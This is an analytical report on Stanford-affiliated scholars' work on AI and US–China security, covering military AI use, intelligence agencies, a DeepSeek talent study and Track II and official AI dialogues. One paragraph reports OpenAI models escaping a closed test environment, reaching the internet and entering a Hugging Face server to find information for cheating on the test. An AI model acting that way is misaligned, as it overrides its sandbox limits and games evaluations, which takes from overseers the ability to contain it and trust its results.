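A more basic objection is that no government lets a language model run its foreign policy. Armed forces use models as tools within a human staff. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Its staff used the model through the Maven Smart System, military software made by Palantir. Rivera and colleagues anticipated the objection. They thought models were more likely to advise than to decide, but warned that automation bias could still leave the models in charge.

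That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't cover cases where a model gives people false information. When the US military nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in 2026, people had drawn an aggressive conclusion from a wrong fact that a model supplied. The model had not recommended force. Neither of the 2024 games could have revealed this weakness, because the players had no reason to doubt their briefings. The games are more relevant to planning, where a model suggests options and people choose among them.

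### What AI changes for intelligence agencies

Amy Zegart, the former co-director who now works mostly at the Hoover Institution and HAI, Stanford's AI institute, studies how intelligence agencies fail to adapt. The amount of data in the world doubles roughly every two years, and much of it comes from public sources such as social media and commercial satellites, according to Stanford HAI's *Integrating AI in the Realm of National Security* (2023). No agency can hire enough people to read it all, so Zegart sees great potential in AI software that can sort it.

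Zegart also argues that agencies need new kinds of information. Power used to depend on things that a spy or a satellite could count, such as tanks and ships, but she thinks it now depends increasingly on data, knowledge and algorithms. Stanford HAI's *AI Reshapes Global Power* (2025) reports her view that such knowledge is hard for governments to control because it arises outside government, starts out unclassified, moves with people and cannot be taken back. She says American agencies cannot properly measure even their own country's technological knowledge, which leaves them poorly prepared to compare it with China's.

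*How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 episode of *World Class*, FSI's podcast, in which Zegart spoke with Colin Kahl. As private companies gain more of the expertise in advanced technology, Zegart sees blind spots that could expose the United States to a technological "Pearl Harbor" from a rival such as China. She calls for independent testing of the most advanced AI models.

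One case they discussed illustrates the dependence on private firms that worries Zegart. During a test that summer, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment, reached the internet and entered a server of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test, according to Kahl's account in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. OpenAI chose the test, ran it and described what went wrong on its own blog, where Kahl learned of it.

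Zegart's main institutional proposal is a new agency for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public information. She wants it to give such material more weight and to let government and industry try out AI tools together. A separate agency would not have to compete for attention inside organizations built to collect secrets. But it would also be another agency whose findings the others could ignore, and poor sharing between agencies was among the failures before the September 11, 2001, attacks.

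Zegart has less patience with companies that set limits on what the government may do. In February 2026 she criticized Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon that it did not want its products used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Henderson's *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, she objected partly because the Pentagon had said it did not contemplate such uses. Henderson replied that it was refreshing to see a chief executive give up a lucrative contract on principle. The two disagree about who should decide how a military uses AI. Zegart's worry about private power supports leaving that decision to elected governments, but it doesn't show that a company must sell to them on any terms. A government's statement of its present plans is also weaker protection than a contract.

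On the podcast Zegart also said that weapons production may become a country's most credible signal of resolve. She calls this the "spear factory", as opposed to the tip of the spear. Her idea fits James Fearon's work on signals, since a factory is expensive to build and hard to fake.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Zegart applied her argument about knowledge to the Chinese company DeepSeek after its R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalog of research, to trace where all 223 researchers named on the company's first five papers had worked or studied. The Hoover Institution published the study with HAI, and CISAC had no formal part in it. In June 2026 Hoover published their update, which covers two more papers.

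| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (about 30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave, and that China trains many others who never come. The first problem is easier for Washington to address, for example through visas and research funding, but the second limits what any such policy can achieve. They write that most of the patterns they found have become stronger since 2025. However, the share of authors with purely Chinese careers fell slightly, and the share with American experience rose. Citations also increased partly because DeepSeek's success led other researchers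 to cite its papers.

Some of the career histories look wrong. The 2025 study lists a Wenfeng Liang among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, studied and worked in China as far as is publicly known. The study also places DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at the drug company Otsuka. OpenAlex has probably merged some people who share a name, a common problem with Chinese names in research catalogs.

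Such errors would mostly add false American affiliations, so the finding that over half the authors trained only in China is probably safe, and the true share may be even higher. The findings about the few dozen who spent time in America are less reliable. A handful of senior namesakes could distort both the claim that this group is the most accomplished and the claim that most of its members went home.

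The study also claims that many of DeepSeek's central researchers had stronger records than their American counterparts, but this depends on which groups are compared. DeepSeek's core team, the 31 people who worked on all five papers, had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for everyone listed on an OpenAI report. The median for DeepSeek's full list was 249.

Even so, two people using a public catalog produced information about a rival's workforce that policymakers could use. This supports Zegart's case for open sources, but because some of the matches were doubtful, an open-source agency would need analysts to check the software's output.

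### A technology guide for policymakers

Zegart and Lin also work together on the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, which explains new technologies to policymakers. The Hoover Institution describes it as a partnership between Hoover and Stanford's School of Engineering, so its connection to CISAC is through individuals. The Interconnect (2025), a podcast with guests from the Council on Foreign Relations, introduced Zegart as the Review's co-chair and Lin as its editor in chief. The Review's 2025 edition called AI a foundational technology that speeds up work in other sciences. It also warned that even the most advanced models fail in ways that are hard to predict.

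### Kahl's five races

Kahl, who heads FSI, thinks Washington oversimplifies its competition with China. Many officials see it as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. In 2025, Kahl and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that there are at least five races. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* summarizes them.

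| Race | The American position, according to Kahl and Mitre | Their main advice |
|---|---|---|
| To innovate | A narrow and fragile lead | Enforce chip controls, secure the labs, and supply energy and talent |
| To use AI in national security | Slow purchasing and late access to new models | Build partnerships between agencies and AI companies |
| To use AI across the economy | Strong in software, behind in manufacturing and robots | Subsidize industrial AI and retrain workers |
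| To supply the world's AI infrastructure | Investment goes to rich partners, which leaves poorer countries to China | Help finance data centers and cloud access in developing countries |
| To the bottom, by cutting corners on safety | Both countries feel the temptation | Rehearse for disasters and cooperate narrowly with China |

They think reaching the frontier first is not enough, because rivals soon have models nearly as good and the advantage then goes to whoever uses them best. Estimates of the American lead over China support this view. In the summer of 2025, Kahl put the lead at perhaps six to nine months, down from a year or two. A year later, on Kahl's podcast, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic still said six to nine months, and Sasha Baker of OpenAI said about six. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best Chinese model with downloadable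 weights only about three months behind the best public American models.

Chhabra said that even a six-month lead in hacking ability matters a great deal to national security. He said the American lead could be about 18 months if Chinese companies did not train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. He also thinks China might already be ahead if the United States did not control chip exports. Anthropic would benefit commercially from stricter rules on its Chinese rivals, so these estimates need independent support.

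Kahl and Mitre's argument also has a weak point, because it depends on followers being able to keep catching up. If the first company with a very capable AI could use it to build better ones faster than others could copy them, a lead of a few months might grow, and the sprint would matter most after all.

Their account of the military race is also out of date. In 2025 Kahl said the United States had not widely integrated AI into military or national security work. Central Command's use of Claude in a major campaign suggests that the obstacles he described, such as slow purchasing, delayed adoption less in wartime. But a military can adopt AI quickly and still use it badly, and the false report about the Chinese ship came from the same year.

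In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, Carnegie's Christopher Chivvis accepted that the United States and China are competing but asked Kahl whether policymakers overstate the threat from China, or from AI itself. Kahl answered that if China dominated the world's AI infrastructure, models shaped by the Chinese Communist Party would spread with it and harm the American way of life. That is a reason to care about the infrastructure race, but a weaker reason to treat every advance in Chinese factories or hospitals as an American loss, since both countries can gain from better medicine and cheaper goods.

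Calling the competition a "race" also makes the fifth item harder to achieve. A government that believes it is losing four contests will be reluctant to slow down for safety, and may suspect that a rival's proposal to do so is a trick. Kahl and Mitre propose starting small, with the United States and China sharing information on AI incidents and safety methods. They point to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow agreed on limits while still competing. Kahl and Schneider have both tried this approach in person, in unofficial talks with Chinese experts.

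## What part do they play in US–China talks on AI?

The Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, not CISAC, have jointly run the main unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. CISAC is connected to it through individual participants. In January 2025, Colin Kahl, who had led the American delegation for a couple of years, opened a public event about the dialogue, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). He introduced himself as a Brookings scholar and a Stanford professor who ran the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, which is a CISAC program, but he didn't name the center. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the dialogue's games, spoke as a Hoover fellow, and the moderator mentioned that she was also a CISAC affiliate.

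Kahl's role since he became head of FSI in January 2026 is unclear. In *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast from summer 2026, two American participants discussed the dialogue without mentioning him. One of them, R. David Edelman, had just presented the dialogue's work at a United Nations conference alongside Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS.

### How the dialogue works

Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue while at Brookings, said that people in both capitals were already talking about an AI arms race in 2018. The two governments trusted each other little and barely discussed the subject. He feared that each would build up its forces against what it imagined the other was doing. Brookings proposed a dialogue to a former Chinese vice foreign minister in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development,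 Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The teams meet in neutral countries, though they met online during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded them, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

For the first few years the teams published nothing. Meserole thinks this privacy and the dinners helped. He also valued an early exercise in which each side wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. A government that believes its rival doesn't understand these dangers will expect the rival to rush unsafe systems into service, and may then rush its own. The memos showed that experts on both sides did understand the dangers, though such experts may have no say over what an army buys.

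Schneider introduced simple hypothetical cases at first and full games later. They covered the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, AI-enabled disinformation, and AI in nuclear use. When she wrote a scenario about an accident, she made sure nobody could tell which country had caused it. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and she found the differences revealing because each side wrote about the dangers that worried it most.

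The dialogue's main published product is a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed its first six entries, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They set the official American and Chinese definitions side by side so that each team could see what the other meant, and did not try to write common ones. They published the glossary that August, and by June 2026 each side had released three reports on terminology. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the working group in 2023, said that terms such as "meaningful human control" led the group to discuss how each country thinks about technology and risk. This work bears on Herbert Lin's complaint that promises of human control leave out what the human is supposed to do.

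The teams disagreed about artificial general intelligence. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, said in January 2025 that the current technical path would not lead to it. Schneider replied that the label matters less than what leaders believe, because a leader who thinks a machine has reached that level may hand it decisions about war.

No participant could speak for either military. Schneider also noted that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for similar public statements from China. A glossary that compares official definitions is limited by what each government chooses to publish.

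### Who deserves credit for the Biden–Xi statement?

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most important result anyone has linked to the dialogue. Kahl and Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, both made that link, and both had a stake in the dialogue's success. Kahl told the Brookings audience that the participants had agreed on this principle and were proud that the two presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and attributed the progress on nuclear weapons to the glossary.

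The order of events supports the participants' accounts to some extent. Before the two governments held their first official AI talks in May 2024, Brookings had already reported that both teams wanted humans to control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But the dialogue isn't needed to explain the American half of the statement. The Pentagon had promised to keep a human in the loop in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which came out while Kahl was the department's policy chief. It is harder to know why China agreed, and the participants' accounts don't explain it. The promise also required fairly little of either government, since neither was openly proposing to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

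*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a 2026 newsletter article, instead credits the official meeting of May 2024 with producing the statement. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, called the Biden administration's one attempt at such talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. If he is right, that meeting probably contributed little to the statement, which came instead from the unofficial talks, ordinary diplomacy over the following six months, or both. But Hass has taken part in the unofficial dialogue for years, so he has some reason to rate it above the official one.

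A modest version of the claim seems most likely. The dialogue gave Chinese experts years to examine the principle without committing their government, so it was familiar when the leaders wanted something to agree on. Edelman said an advantage of such talks is that governments can deny any connection with the results. That deniability also makes it very hard to prove the talks changed anything.

### Kahl's proposals

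Kahl set out his ideas in a written exchange between members of the two delegations, which Melanie Sisson of Brookings opened. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: a technical failure or government decision starts it, a military system acts, the action does harm, and the injured country responds. She wants the two governments to agree on how to rank the dangers. They could multiply the probability of each danger by its seriousness, count the scenarios that could lead to it, or consider how soon the technology will be ready. She admits that all three methods are imperfect and that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities.

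Kahl replied that even if the governments agreed on a ranking, they would still face what he calls a "double-distinguishability problem". Research on past arms control suggests that countries find it hard to cooperate when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike. AI presents this difficulty twice, because software that could serve as a cyberweapon may sit on a civilian network or a military one, and a drone or satellite that carries AI looks much like one that doesn't. An inspection thorough enough to tell the difference could expose weaknesses and secrets, so a government may refuse it even if it has nothing illegal to hide. This is a political reason to think that nobody could verify limits on military AI, in addition to Lin's technical ones.

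Kahl still thinks the two countries should look for "no-regrets" measures, and he lists eight. The table adds a test, based on the problem he raises, of whether one country could tell that the other had broken its commitment.

| Kahl's proposal | Could the other side detect a breach? |
|---|---|
| A shared classification of AI failures and incidents | There is nothing to breach |
| Common definitions of dangerous AI-enabled military actions | There is nothing to breach |
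| An exchange of testing principles and procedures, but not code | Hardly: a military could describe tests that it doesn't run |
| Notice of exercises with AI-enabled forces such as drone swarms, and a report on safety lessons afterwards | Partly: satellites can see a large exercise, but not what controls the drones |
| Standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled system has unintended effects | Often: silence after a visible accident would be obvious |
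| A promise not to fake official messages with AI, and agreed ways to check voices and texts | Often: the checks should expose many fakes |
| Human authorization before any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters | No: a shot looks the same whoever or whatever ordered it |
| A pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command, control and communications | Partly: the victim might find the intrusion, but not whether AI had helped |

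The proposals that do best on this test are about communication. The others can still be useful, because a promise can shape a military's own rules and training even when outsiders can't check it. But the pledge on nuclear command seems poorly defined. A government that finds an intruder in its launch network will be just as alarmed if the intruder is a human hacker working without AI. A pledge against any such interference, with or without AI, would be clearer and would avoid arguments about whether AI was involved.

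Sun Chenghao of CISS, in his reply to Sisson, agrees with much of this but is stricter about human control. He would require a human to approve or supervise nuclear command and the choice of targets for lethal attacks, while allowing some surveillance and supply systems to run without constant human control. He warns that in many systems people do little more than give formal approval, and says governments must be able to show that human control is real. He doesn't explain how they could do so without the intrusive inspections that worry Kahl. His more practical suggestion is a detailed log of AI errors, including decisions that differed greatly from what operators expected.

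Sun and Kahl differ more over what has to come first. Kahl hopes that small technical steps will build a foundation for broader talks. Sun thinks that even the best technical scheme will fail without political trust, and he wants the major powers to agree on which uses of AI are off limits. In the same exchange, Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and sees American export controls as an obstacle to cooperation. Kahl, however, has called for tighter enforcement of those controls in his writing on the AI race.

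### The record of earlier talks

This disagreement is older than the AI dialogue. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, Yao and colleagues, 2020) reviews 22 meetings on nuclear policy that American and Chinese experts held between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Americans argued that working-level cooperation would build confidence that could spread to higher levels, while the Chinese replied that confidence had to begin with the leaders.

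Officials and military officers also took part in these talks, in a private capacity, and the Pentagon spent about $5 million on them. In 2008 American participants heard Chinese experts debate whether to keep their country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They also learned why American assurances about missile defense did not reassure China. American officials said the defenses could not stop a large attack, but Chinese planners planned to retaliate with a small one, using whatever missiles survived a first strike.

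This learning did little to change either government's policy. The Chinese experts seem to have unanimously advised Beijing to accept an American invitation to official talks on strategic stability, but the Communist Party rejected their advice. Brad Roberts, the volume's editor and a regular participant, writes that Washington also did not adapt its policy to what its own experts had learned. In 2019 the Pentagon agency that paid for the talks withdrew its support. Fewer senior Chinese officers were attending, each meeting produced less that was new, and Washington had warned that it would not accept unofficial talks as a permanent substitute for official ones. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, adds that Chinese participants had trouble getting visas and that several were harassed at American airports. Roberts still judges the talks a success, but he lists the failure to start an official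 dialogue among the disappointments.

What experts learn from each other can also fade. Thomas's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* translates an account by Liu Chong, a Chinese participant, of the unofficial nuclear talks that resumed in Shanghai in March 2024. Liu recalls that American scholars used to say their country could live with being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. This time, a well-known American said that this meant retaliation with a few warheads, not dozens or hundreds. China had been enlarging its arsenal, so each side could accuse the other of changing the terms.

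The AI dialogue has done better in one respect, since official talks followed it, although they stopped after one meeting. It also has private funders, so the Pentagon can't end it by cutting its budget, though the funders could. Neither advantage gives it control over what leaders do with its advice.

CISAC has its own history of contacts with China, mostly from before anyone at the center worked on AI. John Lewis and Xue Litai wrote *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), a history of the Chinese nuclear program. After leaving the Pentagon, William Perry led unofficial security talks with the Chinese through a joint Stanford–Harvard project. In 1998, amid allegations of Chinese spying, the United States ended exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories. CISAC published a critical assessment of the congressional report that had made the allegations. Michael May, then CISAC's science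 co-director, edited the assessment. A National Academies committee is also called CISAC, and it is the one that Roberts and colleagues describe as holding arms control talks with Chinese scientists since 1988.

### The official talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years after May 2024. Then President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. It gave no details of the agenda. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, which would include terrorists. That is probably the easiest subject to agree on, because neither government would have to limit its own forces.

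Sun made more ambitious proposals in the June 2026 collection. He suggested building on the Lima statement by asking other nuclear powers to adopt it and by working through nuclear systems step by step to find the risks in each. The step-by-step review resembles Lin's advice to judge AI function by function. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Britain and France have already promised human control, so Russia's adoption of the statement matters most. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks when they met in China that November, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

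Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more written agreements. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries had not yet concluded a memorandum on crisis communication, but agreed to do so "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the visit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing.

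The two governments used different names for the subject. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua wrote "AI" throughout. The difference may be a matter of presentation, but superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, and a drone can mistake a fishing boat for a warship without AI that advanced.

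The Chinese list also leaves open what counts as an AI incident and who has to report one. Kahl's proposed classification of failures would help settle that. Mykel Kochenderfer has said he wants to study how countries can coordinate when such incidents occur.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Taken literally, this goes far beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. China had published a written list after the September visit, but this agreement became public through Bessent's remarks. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding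 would work.

Such a promise is weak if it only requires people to be "involved," since people were involved throughout the near-interception of the Chinese ship. But a strict rule for every military decision would rule out automatic defenses against incoming missiles, which neither military is likely to give up. Kahl's proposal for peacetime encounters is narrower and more useful. It lists the situations it covers, such as one aircraft intercepting another, and requires a person to give permission before any weapon fires.
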